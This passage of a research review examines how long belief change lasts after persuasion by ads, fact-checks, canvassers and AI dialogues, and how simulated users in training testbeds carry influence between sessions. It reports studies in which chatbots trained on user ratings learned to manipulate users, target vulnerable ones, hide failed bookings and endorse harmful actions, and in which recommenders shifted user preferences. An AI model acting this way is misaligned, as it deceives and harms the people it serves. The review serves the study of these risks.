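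A fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again. Neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on these later gifts.

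The AI's advantage over the canvassers fell from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), so as much as a third of it could have survived. The second gift is also an imperfect test of whether the persuasion lasted, because someone who still thinks well of the charity may feel that they have already given.

### The results together

The table lists the main estimates. Where a study gives an interval only for the later effect, the range in the last column is that interval divided by the immediate effect, which slightly understates the uncertainty.

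| Message | Study | Sample | Lag | Share retained | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertising | Hill and colleagues | US voters in 2000 | At least 6 weeks | Some, after quick loss of most of the effect | Not a randomised experiment |
| Party cues | Tappin and Hewitt | 773 US adults | 3 days | 48% | 10 to 84% |
| Partisan video, MSNBC | Baum and colleagues | 1,830 US adults across all groups | About 1 week | 47% | About 11 to 83% |
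| Partisan video, Fox | Baum and colleagues | Same experiment | About 1 week | 37% | About −20 to 93% |
| Fact-checks | *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* | 17,629 people at the start | 1 week | 48.9% | Effect distinguishable from zero |
| Fact-checks, six issues | Same errata | Smaller group with a third survey | Over 2 weeks | 34.3% | −7 to 76% |
| Short texts, videos and question frames | Coppock | 18 experiments, mostly online workers | About 10 days | 44% | Standard error of 2 points |
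| Newspaper opinion articles | Coppock | One of the 18 experiments | 30 days | 50% | Standard error of 2.4 points |
| AI conversation, GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | UK adults | 1 month | 36% and 42% | Both clearly above zero |
| AI conversation, several models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 2,782 UK adults across all groups | Median 10 months | 14% | About 3 to 26% |
| Human conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Same follow-up | Median 10 months | 5% | About −15 to 26% |
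| Conversation about a donation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | UK adults | About 4.5 months | No detectable effect | AI's lead over canvassers: about −15 to 34% retained |

The estimates at three days, one week and ten days are all close to half. An exponential curve that halved in three days would fall to 10 percent by day ten. This suggests that much of the loss happens in the first few days and the rest fades more slowly. But the studies used different messages and participants, which could also produce this pattern. Coppock's study of opinion articles is better evidence for this pattern because the same people answered three times.

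Little is known about how belief change fades in the first month after a conversation with AI, because neither of the two large studies surveyed anyone between the end of the conversation and the one-month point. A chatbot's user might return the next day or the next week, so retention over that shorter gap determines how much of a belief change remains at the user's next rating.

### Repeated exposure

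All the figures so far describe a single message or conversation, but people watch the same channel and use the same chatbot many times. Suppose each session adds 10 points and half the existing shift fades before the next. The shift just after each session would be 10 points, then 15, then 17.5, and would approach 20. If the second session only repeated arguments the user had already heard, it might just restore the shift to 10.

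Earlier experiments disagree about whether repeated exposure adds to the effect. Baum and colleagues cite one by Levendusky in which a second exposure to like-minded partisan news polarised attitudes further, but by less than the first. They also cite work by Lecheler and de Vreese that suggests repetition may add nothing.

Baum and colleagues tested whether the effects of repeated messages accumulate in a separate experiment on legalising marijuana. It began in November 2017 with 7,385 participants, who answered three surveys about a week apart. In each of the first two surveys, a random half read an assigned article from Fox, MSNBC or a food outlet, and the others chose their own. Participants could therefore receive the same channel's message twice, once or not at all.

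To measure fading, the researchers looked at people who were assigned an article in the first survey and chose freely in the second. One Fox article against legalisation moved attitudes by 0.13 standard deviations at first and by 0.21 in the third survey. The effect of the MSNBC article was too small to detect at any point. The increase for Fox does not cleanly measure retention, because people had read another article in between. About a third chose the same outlet again, although the first assignment did not noticeably change what they chose.

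Accumulation could be measured only in the 1,192 people who were assigned articles in both surveys. They were divided among nine possible combinations, each with at most 148 people. Two Fox articles did not have a reliably larger effect than one, but the 95 percent interval for the effect of two ran from −4.97 to 5.65 times the first-survey effect of one. Because that range includes both a strong reversal and a fivefold increase, the null result is not evidence that persuasion fails to accumulate.

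Baum and colleagues then calculated how many participants an experiment would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between one exposure and two. If two Fox articles had exactly twice the effect of one, the original nine-group design would need 36,439 people. A design with only three groups (two food articles, a food article then a Fox article, and two Fox articles) would need 12,146. They consider an effect that large unlikely because they expect the second exposure to have less effect than the first. They conclude that, without strong modelling assumptions, realistic experiments cannot measure how partisan media effects accumulate.

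Fading makes the difference even harder to detect. Two equally effective articles have twice the effect of one only if the first article's effect hasn't faded by the time people read the second. If half of it has faded, the total is only 1.5 times the effect of one article. The experiment must then detect a difference half as large, which requires roughly four times as many people, or about 49,000 in the three-group design.

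Conversations with AI are a more promising subject because their immediate effects are much larger. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a shift of 12.9 points is nearly four times the Fox effect in standardised terms, and the required sample falls with the square of that ratio. The same three-group design would then need about 3,000 to 4,000 people to complete both sessions, which is well within the scale of existing AI experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the effect of repeated conversations as a question for future research.

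## Evidence that some belief change lasts, and what might explain it

Most persuasive effects shrink within days or weeks, but a few studies have found changes that lasted for months. The best known of these studies is about belief in conspiracy theories, which researchers had often assumed a short conversation could not change for long.

### The 2024 conspiracy dialogues

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two experiments with people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence they thought supported it. A language model restated the theory, and the participant rated the restatement from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). A computer randomly assigned participants to either a three-round dialogue in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against their theory or a conversation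 with the AI about an unrelated subject. Everyone then rated the restatement again.

The dialogue reduced belief in the chosen theory by about 20 percent. From the average starting rating of about 80 in later replications, that would be a drop of about 16 points. The effects in the two experiments were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, unusually large for an attempt to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory.

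The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after about ten days and after two months, when the effect was still present. The follow-ups covered only that experiment, which had 748 of the 2,094 participants by the corrected count. Return rates for the first follow-up were almost identical in the two groups, at 78.0 and 78.7 percent, so dropout is less likely to explain the result.

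The dialogues also lowered belief in a set of popular conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed, and two months later it was still down by 2.46 points. This drop is small compared with the change in belief in the theory under discussion, but it suggests that some participants had become more sceptical in general.

### The correction

In June 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan reports that the researchers applied their screening criteria differently in the article and in the published analysis code, and that an error in merging code added extra rows to the public dataset. As a result, other people had trouble reproducing some of the article's numbers.

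The researchers gave the journal a corrected analysis built from the raw data and said its results matched the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying none of the findings or conclusions would change.

The corrected data archive followed on 29 September 2026. It contains 748 screened participants from the first experiment and 1,346 from the second. Of these, 2,044 gave complete ratings before and after the conversation. The correction keeps the original restrictions on who counted in the persistence analysis. The archive's summary again reports that belief fell by about 20 percent and that the effect remained two months later, but it does not give the share of the effect that remained, which an incentive calculation needs.

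Independent replication is more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. In the reported statement, he did not specify whether those experiments included follow-ups. The original researchers also repeated the procedure with new participants in 2026 and again found a large immediate effect, but they measured belief only in the same session. The immediate effect is therefore well established, while the two-month result rests mainly on one experiment.

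### Later studies of lasting change

Other researchers have used similar dialogues on more politically charged beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* that the dialogues reduced belief in a family of theories that has circulated for centuries. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues on Democracy* that they reduced false beliefs about stolen elections. Both results widen the range of beliefs that a dialogue can reduce, but they are not evidence about how long the reduction lasts.

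*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that accurate information produced a lasting increase in Republicans' general confidence in American elections and in their belief that the 2020 and 2024 elections were free of widespread fraud. Earlier studies had failed to bring these beliefs into line with the evidence. The lasting change is notable because distrust of elections had become central to many Republicans' political identity, so one might expect it to return.

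The experiments on the Trump and Kirk shootings produced more mixed results. Costello and colleagues asked about new events in those follow-ups, so the results show only whether scepticism carried over to them.

Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police found a gunman on his property, and the researchers surveyed their earlier participants about this second attempt. Of those who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt, 270 answered. People who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely than the control group to believe that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt (odds ratio 0.52, 95 percent interval 0.31 to 0.84). If half the control group had held that belief, about 34 percent of the chatbot group would have held it (interval 24 to 46 percent). The chatbot group was also less likely to think that the truth would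 stay hidden from most people.

The Kirk follow-up, by contrast, found no detectable effect on beliefs about the church shooting. Costello and colleagues suggest that there may have been less conspiracy belief to reduce, since participants' average rating was 48 for the church shooting, compared with 65 for the attempt on Trump. The similarity of the events may also matter, because a second gunman pursuing the same politician resembles the first far more than an attack on a church resembles the killing of an activist. The researchers preregistered the Kirk analysis but not the Trump study, so the Kirk result deserves somewhat more trust.

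A well-known field experiment that involved no AI also found lasting change. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla's study, published in 2016, tested deep canvassing, in which a canvasser has a longer and more personal conversation than usual on a voter's doorstep. Canvassers in South Florida talked with voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to consider how the world looks to transgender people. Prejudice was still lower three months later. The conversations also raised support for a law against discrimination, even after the researchers showed voters opposing arguments.

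That experiment and the conspiracy dialogues both used conversation but had little else in common, since the experiment changed an attitude towards a group of people and the dialogues changed beliefs about whether events had happened. A satisfactory explanation of durability would have to account for both results, and for why only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained ten months after the British policy conversations of 2026.

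### New information

One possible explanation is that people can retain a fact they learn, whereas a message that only draws attention to a familiar consideration loses its effect when their attention shifts. Coppock's panel experiments fit this explanation, since he found the highest retention for messages that supplied new information. An AI that answers someone's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory gives that person a lot of new information.

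Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, tested whether the information itself changed people's minds. In their first study, 1,290 American conspiracy believers each had one of eight versions of the dialogue, most of which altered a single feature. The table shows how far belief fell on the 100-point scale from the start to the end of the session.

| Version of the dialogue | Mean fall in belief |
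|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Participants hear in advance that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated statement omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 |
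| AI persuades without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly weaker. In that version, the AI still told participants that their theory was false, but belief fell only about a third as much as in the standard version. Among people who began above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7 percent ended below it, compared with 16.5 percent after the standard dialogue.

The other comparisons are less precise than the table may suggest. Each had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 6 to 7 points, which is more than half the standard effect, so a feature that contributed a quarter of the effect could easily have gone undetected. The data do support the weaker conclusion that every version except the one without facts produced at least half the standard effect, with an estimated probability of 97 percent or more for each.

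Without the facts, the AI told many more stories, used more metaphors, and talked more about the harm that conspiracy beliefs do to others. Some of the shortfall could therefore come from stories that irritated people. But Costello and colleagues found that larger falls in belief were associated with more factual argument, both in their analysis of the AI's messages and in participants' own explanations.

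A second study of 903 people used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to compare the dialogue with a single message tailored to the participant. Relative to a control conversation, the dialogue reduced belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3. The message alone produced an estimated 79 percent of the dialogue's effect (interval 58 to 101 percent), so back-and-forth conversation may help, but most of the effect occurred without it.

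Generic information is much less effective than the dialogue. In the Trump and Kirk experiments, a third group read a list of verified facts about the event. Costello and colleagues found that the dialogue reduced people's belief in their own theory by 5.6 points more than the list did after the Trump shooting, and by 6.5 points more after the Kirk killing. The dialogue's total effect was about 7 points in each case, so the list lowered belief by only about a point. The facts apparently have to address a person's particular reasons for believing the theory.

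These comparisons show that relevant facts make the immediate effect larger, but something else could make it last. A direct test would resurvey participants in the standard and fact-free versions a month later and compare the share of the effect each group retained. It would need a large sample because the fact-free effect is only 3.8 points. If 40 percent of that survived instead of 80 percent, the difference would be 1.5 points. Judging by the precision of the original estimate, roughly 700 people would need to return in the fact-free group alone, which originally had 129.

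Some existing results do not fit the information account well. Fact-checks supply new information almost by definition, yet only about half their effect remained after a week. Deep canvassing changed attitudes for months, although it relied more on asking voters to take another person's perspective than on telling them facts. Because very little was known about the gunman in the Trump shooting, the AI used fewer factual arguments than it does against older theories and more often urged people to withhold judgement when evidence was scarce. Scepticism still carried over to a new event two months later.

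Facts about a particular claim may make a change in belief about that claim last, while general advice about how to judge evidence may transfer better to new claims. The Trump result is too imprecise to establish this, and nobody randomly assigned which arguments the AI used.

The kind of belief may also matter. A conspiracy theory is a claim that something happened, and a good rebuttal is as relevant two months later as it was on the day. An opinion on a policy also depends on values and on how a person weighs competing considerations, so someone can remember a fact about a tax but give it a different weight a month later. This would explain why the effects of dialogues lasted longer for conspiracy theories than for policy, although the studies also differed in their models, countries and delays.

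### Careful thought

A second explanation is how carefully people think about a message. The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed, distinguishes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people examine the arguments and relate them to what they already know. On the peripheral route, they rely on something simpler, such as whether the speaker seems to be an expert. The model predicts that attitudes formed on the central route will last longer, because people have connected them to other beliefs and can work out the reasons again.

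The conspiracy dialogues seem to fit the central route, since participants wrote out their own evidence and then read a detailed response to it. The model could also explain deep canvassing, because a voter who spends ten minutes reflecting on the treatment of transgender people is thinking carefully, even if few facts come up. This breadth is an advantage over the information account, but it is also a weakness, because a researcher who already knows that a change lasted can almost always attribute it to careful thought.

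A fair test needs a prediction made before anyone knows which effects lasted. The comparison between AI and human persuaders comes close, because Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to think that the AI's long, rapid messages would discourage critical thought. Their follow-up did not support the resulting prediction that the AI's effect would fade faster. Nobody measured how carefully participants thought, so a defender of the model could reply that people considered the AI's messages as carefully as the human persuaders' messages.

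*Just the Facts* offers a more direct measure of people's thinking habits. At the first follow-up of the 2024 experiment, participants had completed a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking, the willingness to revise a belief in response to evidence against it. Costello and colleagues compared 365 people from the debunking group with 258 controls. The immediate effect was 3.7 points larger for people who scored one standard deviation higher on the questionnaire. The difference was statistically significant in a standard regression, but a Bayesian comparison, which weighs how well the data fit each hypothesis, gave almost no evidence either way.

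Cause and effect could also be reversed, because people answered the questionnaire after the conversation, and someone who has just abandoned a cherished theory may feel unusually open-minded. The result also concerns only how far people moved at first. Chong and Druckman's experiment on urban growth is better evidence on lasting change. The most thoughtful participants kept their new opinions longest, but people who enjoy thinking may also differ from others in other ways, such as how much they already knew.

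### What people hear afterwards

An effect may fade because people later hear opposing arguments, as they do every day about policy. If a chatbot persuades someone to support a tax, that person will also hear politicians attack it on the news. The control group will hear the same attacks, but they have no newly formed opinion to lose. Few people hear new defences of the theory that the moon landings were fake. If opposing messages cause most of the fading, a change of mind about an old conspiracy theory should last longer than one about a current controversy.

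Conspiracy believers may, however, have friends who share the theory and will argue for it again. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them agreed with the theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the dialogue still reduced belief by 7.3 points relative to the control group. Across the whole sample, the effect did not clearly vary with the amount of agreement. But participants gave their final rating before they spoke to any of these people again, so the study did not test whether friends later undo the change.

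Broockman and Kalla came closer to a test by exposing voters to opposing arguments, and support for the law survived. But one opposing message in an experiment is much less exposure than months of them in ordinary life. A stronger test would randomly assign some participants to receive counterarguments between the conversation and the follow-up. If the effect faded much faster in these participants than in the others, the counterarguments would account for the difference. If it faded at the same rate in both groups, forgetting or another internal process would better explain the fading.

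### A possible sleeper effect

The average could also stay flat over two months because two opposite changes cancel out. Some people may forget the arguments while others, who discounted them at first, come to accept them. The second change would be a sleeper effect, which could happen if conspiracy believers who distrust AI remember the evidence but forget that it came from a chatbot.

The dialogues clearly meet one of Kumkale and Albarracín's conditions for such growth, since their arguments had a strong initial impact. They less clearly meet the condition that the reason for doubt also had a strong impact. When Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments with 2,594 people, they found that distrust of AI reduced the immediate effect only a little. Each extra point of trust in AI, on a seven-point scale, went with an effect 2.1 points larger, and people one standard deviation below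 average in trust still reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than controls.

This leaves limited room for a later increase, and the Kirk follow-up also found no sign of one. Costello and colleagues split the debunking chatbot's later effect into a part that passed through the immediate change in belief and a part that appeared only afterwards. The second part was indistinguishable from zero, both for general conspiracy beliefs and for beliefs about the church shooting. A small sleeper effect remains possible, because the split relies on the same non-causal regression as their persistence analysis and the follow-up concerned other beliefs.

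### The way researchers measure belief

The apparent durability might also come from how the survey measured belief. In the original procedure, participants rated a statement that an AI had written from their own account, and the statement often included the evidence they had cited. Someone who conceded that this evidence was wrong might lower their rating but still believe the theory for other reasons. The lower rating could easily last for two months without much change in the underlying belief.

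The sixth row of the table addresses this possibility. When the AI left the participant's evidence out of the statement, belief fell by 13.3 points, at least as much as in the standard version. Rating the belief before elaborating on the evidence also made little difference. These checks are evidence against the idea that the wording creates most of the immediate effect, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate contribution.

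Regression to the mean is another concern. Researchers admit only people who rate their theory at or above 50, and some qualify only because random error raised their first rating. Their next rating will tend to be lower, whatever conversation they have. In the second study of *Just the Facts*, the control group's ratings fell by 1.4 points and the full dialogue group's by 14.6. A researcher who followed only the dialogue group would count all 14.6 points as persuasion. If the real effect then vanished, the group would still be about 1.4 points below where it began, and nearly 10 percent of the change would seem permanent. Subtracting the control group's ratings at every survey removes the problem.

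Participants might also lower their ratings to please the researchers. Costello and colleagues cite earlier work in which this wish to please had little effect on anonymous online experiments, and they consider it implausible that people would still remember after one or two months what the researchers wanted. The point about memory is persuasive for the Trump follow-up, which concerned an event that happened after the conversation. It is weaker when people see the same statement again, since the statement may remind them of the earlier session and the number they chose.

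Measurement error therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between conspiracy beliefs and policy opinions, but it could explain part of it, because the studies did not ask comparable questions. The conspiracy experiments selected people with strong beliefs and asked each about a statement specific to them, while the policy experiments averaged over supporters and opponents of the same statements. A single experiment that applied both procedures to both kinds of belief, with the same follow-up dates, would separate the effect of the topic from the effect of the method.

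### Harmful changes of belief

Nearly all the lasting changes described so far moved people towards the evidence or reduced prejudice. A system optimised for higher ratings might instead get them by making a user believe something false, and there is very little evidence on how long such a belief would last.

Costello and colleagues warn that bad actors could use their method to strengthen belief in emerging conspiracy theories, and note that researchers have already shown this for older ones. In one such study, from 2026, an AI persuaded people to believe conspiracy theories, and the researchers then corrected those beliefs. Correcting them was responsible, but it means the study cannot show how long the beliefs would have lasted otherwise.

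A survey after the correction could still give a lower limit on how much of the effect would have lasted without it. Suppose a conversation raises belief in a false claim by 12 points, the researchers correct it, and 3 points remain a month later. If the correction did not strengthen the belief, at least 25 percent of the effect would have lasted without it. A more effective correction lowers this limit and makes the survey less informative. If nothing remains, the limit is zero, and anywhere from none to all of the effect could have lasted without the correction.

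Retention figures from debunking cannot simply be applied to newly adopted false beliefs, which may last for more or less time than corrections. Someone who has given up a false theory and looks into it again will mostly find more evidence against it, which should help the change last. Someone who has just adopted a false theory may look it up and find it refuted, or may seek out people who share it and hear it confirmed every day. Thorson's belief echoes suggest another asymmetry, since false information can continue to influence attitudes even after people accept the correction.

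Researchers can reduce the ethical problem by choosing harmless false beliefs, such as a wrong answer to a trivia question or a false detail about an imaginary politician. They can then wait a month before correcting them. But people have little reason to defend a belief about an imaginary politician, and no friends who share it, so how long it lasts may not predict well how long belief in a conspiracy theory would last. Policy issues on which reasonable people disagree are more realistic, and persuasion in either direction is easier to justify. The ten-month figure of 14 percent comes from conversations about such issues. However, it describes ordinary political persuasion, and most of the arguments people heard could have been sound.

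Delaying the correction by a few days would be easier to defend than delaying it by several months, and would cover the period when most other persuasive effects fade fastest. But some participants would hold a false belief during those days, might act on it or pass it on, and might never return to hear the correction. Those who didn't return would be the hardest to correct, and the researchers couldn't know what they still believed.

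## What simulated users keep between conversations

How long a simulated user stays persuaded, and whether that matters in training, depends on three design choices that are easy to confuse: when the program resets the user, how the user's state changes once the system stops influencing it, and how much of the later reward counts in training.

### Three separate choices

Every testbed eventually resets its users because training needs many fresh runs. Suppose a chatbot raises a simulated user's agreement with a policy from 45 to 55. If the episode ends with the conversation, the next episode begins at 45 or with a different user, so the per-session retention ρ is 0. If the episode covers ten weekly sessions, the change can last until the tenth session.

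In a longer episode, the designer also has to specify whether the user's belief stays at 55, falls back towards 45 or keeps rising when later sessions are about something else. This depends on the update rule, the equation or procedure that produces the user's next state from the current one.

The horizon H and the discount factor γ are training settings, and changing them does not alter the user. With H = 1, training does not reward a system for making a belief change last a year, although the system may still cause such a change by accident. With H = 10 and a reset after every conversation, training counts the reward from ten conversations, but a change to the user in the first cannot affect the other nine. A testbed can measure the reward from lasting influence only if the user's state carries over between conversations and training counts the later ones.

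### A user who starts afresh

In their 2024 experiments, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots in four environments and reset the simulated user after each short conversation. In the therapy environment, users describe a problem such as gambling or anger. In the booking environment, the chatbot tries to buy a ticket with a tool that always fails, and the user cannot see the failure. In the advice environment, users ask whether to do something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time. In the political environment, users ask questions that reveal their opinions. The therapy and political conversations last one turn, and the booking and advice conversations last two.

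Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, wrote 3,200 openings for each variant of an environment, enough that training never repeated one. A therapy opening gives the user's age, occupation, history, habits of thought and character traits, and then a first message.

A second, smaller language model then rates each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's perspective. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Williams and colleagues labeled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs down, trained the chatbot on those labels, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

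Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Some chatbots encouraged drug use or violence, the advice chatbot left out the drawbacks of the harmful action, and the political chatbot agreed with extreme views. Filtering the training data with another language model stopped the booking chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

In the experiment where only 2 percent of therapy users rewarded harmful replies, the descriptions of those users suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. To test whether the chatbot needed such an obvious cue, Williams and colleagues ran a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, whose descriptions differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another version, both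 groups had identical openings, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by talking with them. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent with the rest.

Claude wrote each user's description in advance. The description appears in the chatbot's prompt as a memory, as if the chatbot had learned it in earlier conversations, but nothing the chatbot says in one conversation changes the description it receives in the next. The experiments therefore cannot show whether a chatbot would accept a worse rating today to change a user's belief and get better ratings next week, although they do show that reward from a single conversation is enough to teach a chatbot to manipulate users and to choose which ones.

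The advice environment comes closest, because the first reply can affect the rating of the second. A language model then estimates how likely the user is to take the harmful action, and the program draws the outcome at random and adds it to the conversation. Users who take the action have a good experience and tend to rate the next reply higher. The influence lasts one turn, and then the episode ends.

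Williams and colleagues also trained over as many as ten steps. Training became unstable, and harmful behaviour increased little compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to a weak training method, so the result is poor evidence that longer horizons are harmless. Their terminology also reflects the short horizon. They call the behaviour they found "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user.

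### Users who carry a state forward

Three 2022 studies of recommender systems used equations to carry a user's preferences from one recommendation to the next. All three represent the user's preference as one vector in a space of possible content and each item as another. The more closely an item's vector aligns with the preference vector, the more the user likes the item.

One can measure how much of an induced change a simulated user keeps by letting the system push one copy of the user towards some kind of content while leaving an identical copy alone. After the pushing stops, the system shows both copies either nothing or the same neutral content. The change can last in one case and fade in the other.

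#### Exposure and adaptation

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after seeing them more often. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, represent it with the rule

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,(v_t - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the preference at step t, $v_t$ is the item shown and k is a number between 0 and 1. Each item moves the preference a fraction k of the way towards itself. If the system keeps showing one item, the preference converges on it.

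If the system shows nothing, neither copy moves and the difference between them is permanent. If both copies see the same neutral items, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the item:

$$p^{T}_{t+1} - p^{C}_{t+1} = (1-k)\,(p^{T}_t - p^{C}_t).$$

T is the copy that the system pushed, and C is the control. With k = 0.1, a value that Curmei and colleagues use in their simulations, 35 percent of the difference between them remains after ten items. The rule doesn't include forgetting, but new content overwrites the old influence, much as later news might in a person.

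Curmei and colleagues also model hedonic adaptation, the tendency of happiness to return to a usual level after a change. Their rule replaces the item with a fixed baseline b:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + k\,(b - p_t).$$

The same subtraction gives a retention of 1 − k per step, but now the change fades regardless of what the system shows. If b is the user's starting preference, the user gradually returns to it. With k = 0.01, the half-life is about 69 steps. A state that carries over can therefore be temporary. The change fades along the exponential curve without a floor, a curve that fitted Coppock's newspaper experiment badly.

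Their third rule models operant conditioning, in which people seek out what has rewarded them and avoid what has disappointed them. A preference moves towards an item that is better than expected and away from one that is worse. In the simulations, a recommender that always chose the item with the highest predicted rating first strengthened the user's preference for it. Once the user's expectations had risen to match, a slight disappointment reversed the change, and the preference fell almost to zero before a new cycle began. An induced preference can therefore disappear while the system is still recommending the item. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest that their equation may be wrong.

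They did not train any of their recommenders on later reward. Each followed a fixed rule, such as choosing at random or favouring items with high predicted ratings. One rule recommended only items on the side towards which the user's preference had just moved. Under mere exposure, it achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than the ordinary rule, but it did worse when preferences never changed. Moving the user's preferences improved results in this simulation, but the researchers wrote that strategy by hand, so the result cannot show that training would discover it.

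The psychological experiments behind these rules are a poor guide to k for a political belief. In one, happiness with a sticker fell 4.5 points out of 100 over three days. In another, enjoyment of a song fell 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. Curmei and colleagues say their models need testing against real data before anyone uses them to represent users of a real system.

#### Preferences that reinforce themselves

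Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. Their rule is

$$\tilde{p}_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t,$$

after which the program rescales the preference to length 1. The item is $q_t$, and $p_t \cdot q_t$ is the user's liking for it, from −1 to 1. The number η sets how far one item moves the user.

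When the system repeats an item that the user likes, each showing divides tan θ by 1 + η, where θ is the angle between the user's preference and the item. With η = 0.1, ten showings reduce an angle of 60 degrees to about 34 degrees and raise the user's liking from 0.5 to 0.83. A user who starts with a liking of −0.5 moves to −0.83. The mere-exposure effect would have made that second user like the item more, so the update rule determines the direction of the influence as well as how long it lasts.

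If the recommendations stop, the preference stays where it is. Neutral content has a less predictable effect. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work showing that, under this rule, users who all see the same random content eventually gather at two opposite poles. The induced difference between the two copies of one user would therefore either disappear or grow until the copies want opposite things. A small difference is more likely to disappear, because the copies are less likely to fall on opposite sides of the line that divides the poles.

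In one version of the model, η shrinks as the user sees more items. Later items then overwrite less of an earlier shift, so an early influence lasts longer than the same influence applied later.

Dean and Morgenstern add up the user's liking over all steps without discounting. A system can come close to the maximum by repeating any item the user already likes a little, and its total shortfall stays below a fixed amount however long the simulation runs. Planning ahead therefore adds little even under this long-horizon objective, because a crude strategy that shifts the user's preferences scores almost as high as a perfect one. For this reason, they go on to design recommendations that keep the user's preferences approximately where they started.

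#### Preferences that users choose

Carroll and colleagues used a more complicated user in their 2022 recommender study. A preference is a direction on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. At each step, the user picks a new preference. A candidate u′ is more likely the higher its value

$$V(u') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,0.9\,(x \cdot u_t) + 0.1\,(x \cdot u')\,\right],$$

where $u_t$ is the present preference and x is the item the user expects to choose. The user mostly judges future content by present taste but gives some weight to how much a new taste would enjoy it. For this to work, x has to depend on u′. Otherwise the first term would be the same for every candidate, and the user's present preference would have no effect on the next one.

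The simulation has two attractors, at 80 and 270 degrees, where users choose more predictably and so get more of what they like. With random recommendations, users drift towards 80 degrees. The recommender that Carroll and colleagues trained for long-term engagement drives them towards 270.

They did not report what happens if such a user then receives random recommendations, but the rule allows a rough calculation. By the user's own valuation, keeping a preference of 270 degrees is worth about 0.86. Returning to 130 degrees has a negative value because it would lead to choices the user currently dislikes. Random variation could still move some users away from 270 degrees, but nothing pulls them back to where they began. The model cannot simulate showing the user nothing, since the user has to choose an item at every step.

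Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of credit for later reward by comparing two recommenders that faced the same users with the same update rule. They trained one with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, at which the tenth step counts 91 percent as much as the first, and the other with γ = 0. The second recommender got no credit in training for later reward that came from changing users, but it still shifted their preferences in the same direction, though by less. A measured shift in users' preferences therefore does not establish that the system had a long-run incentive to cause it.

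Carroll and colleagues also rewarded a long-horizon recommender for choosing content that suited the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have had under random recommendations. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the score based on the user's initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. Curmei and colleagues criticise the study for not discussing whether its theory of chosen preferences applies to recommendation.

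| Simulated user | If the system shows nothing | If the system shows neutral content | Reward that training counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Reset | Reset | One or two turns |
| Curmei and colleagues, mere exposure | Shift stays | Fades by 10% per item at k = 0.1 | None, fixed rules |
| Curmei and colleagues, hedonic adaptation | Fades by 1% per step at k = 0.01 | Same | None, fixed rules |
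| Dean and Morgenstern | Shift stays | Disappears or grows | No training, total liking without discounting |
| Carroll and colleagues, 2022 | Impossible | Mostly stays, once the user is near 270 degrees | γ = 0.99 or γ = 0 |

A step has no fixed length in days in any of these equations. If a step is one item in a feed, a half-life of 69 steps might pass in an evening. If a step is a weekly conversation, the same half-life is more than a year. The figures in the table cannot be compared with human retention until someone decides how much time a step represents.

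### Where a language model stores the change

When a language model plays the user, there is often no number for the user's belief. *SimulatorArena* (2025), a benchmark for testing simulated users, describes the user's message at turn t as a random draw,

$$y_t \sim \pi_u(\,\cdot \mid I,\, S,\, H_{t-1}),$$

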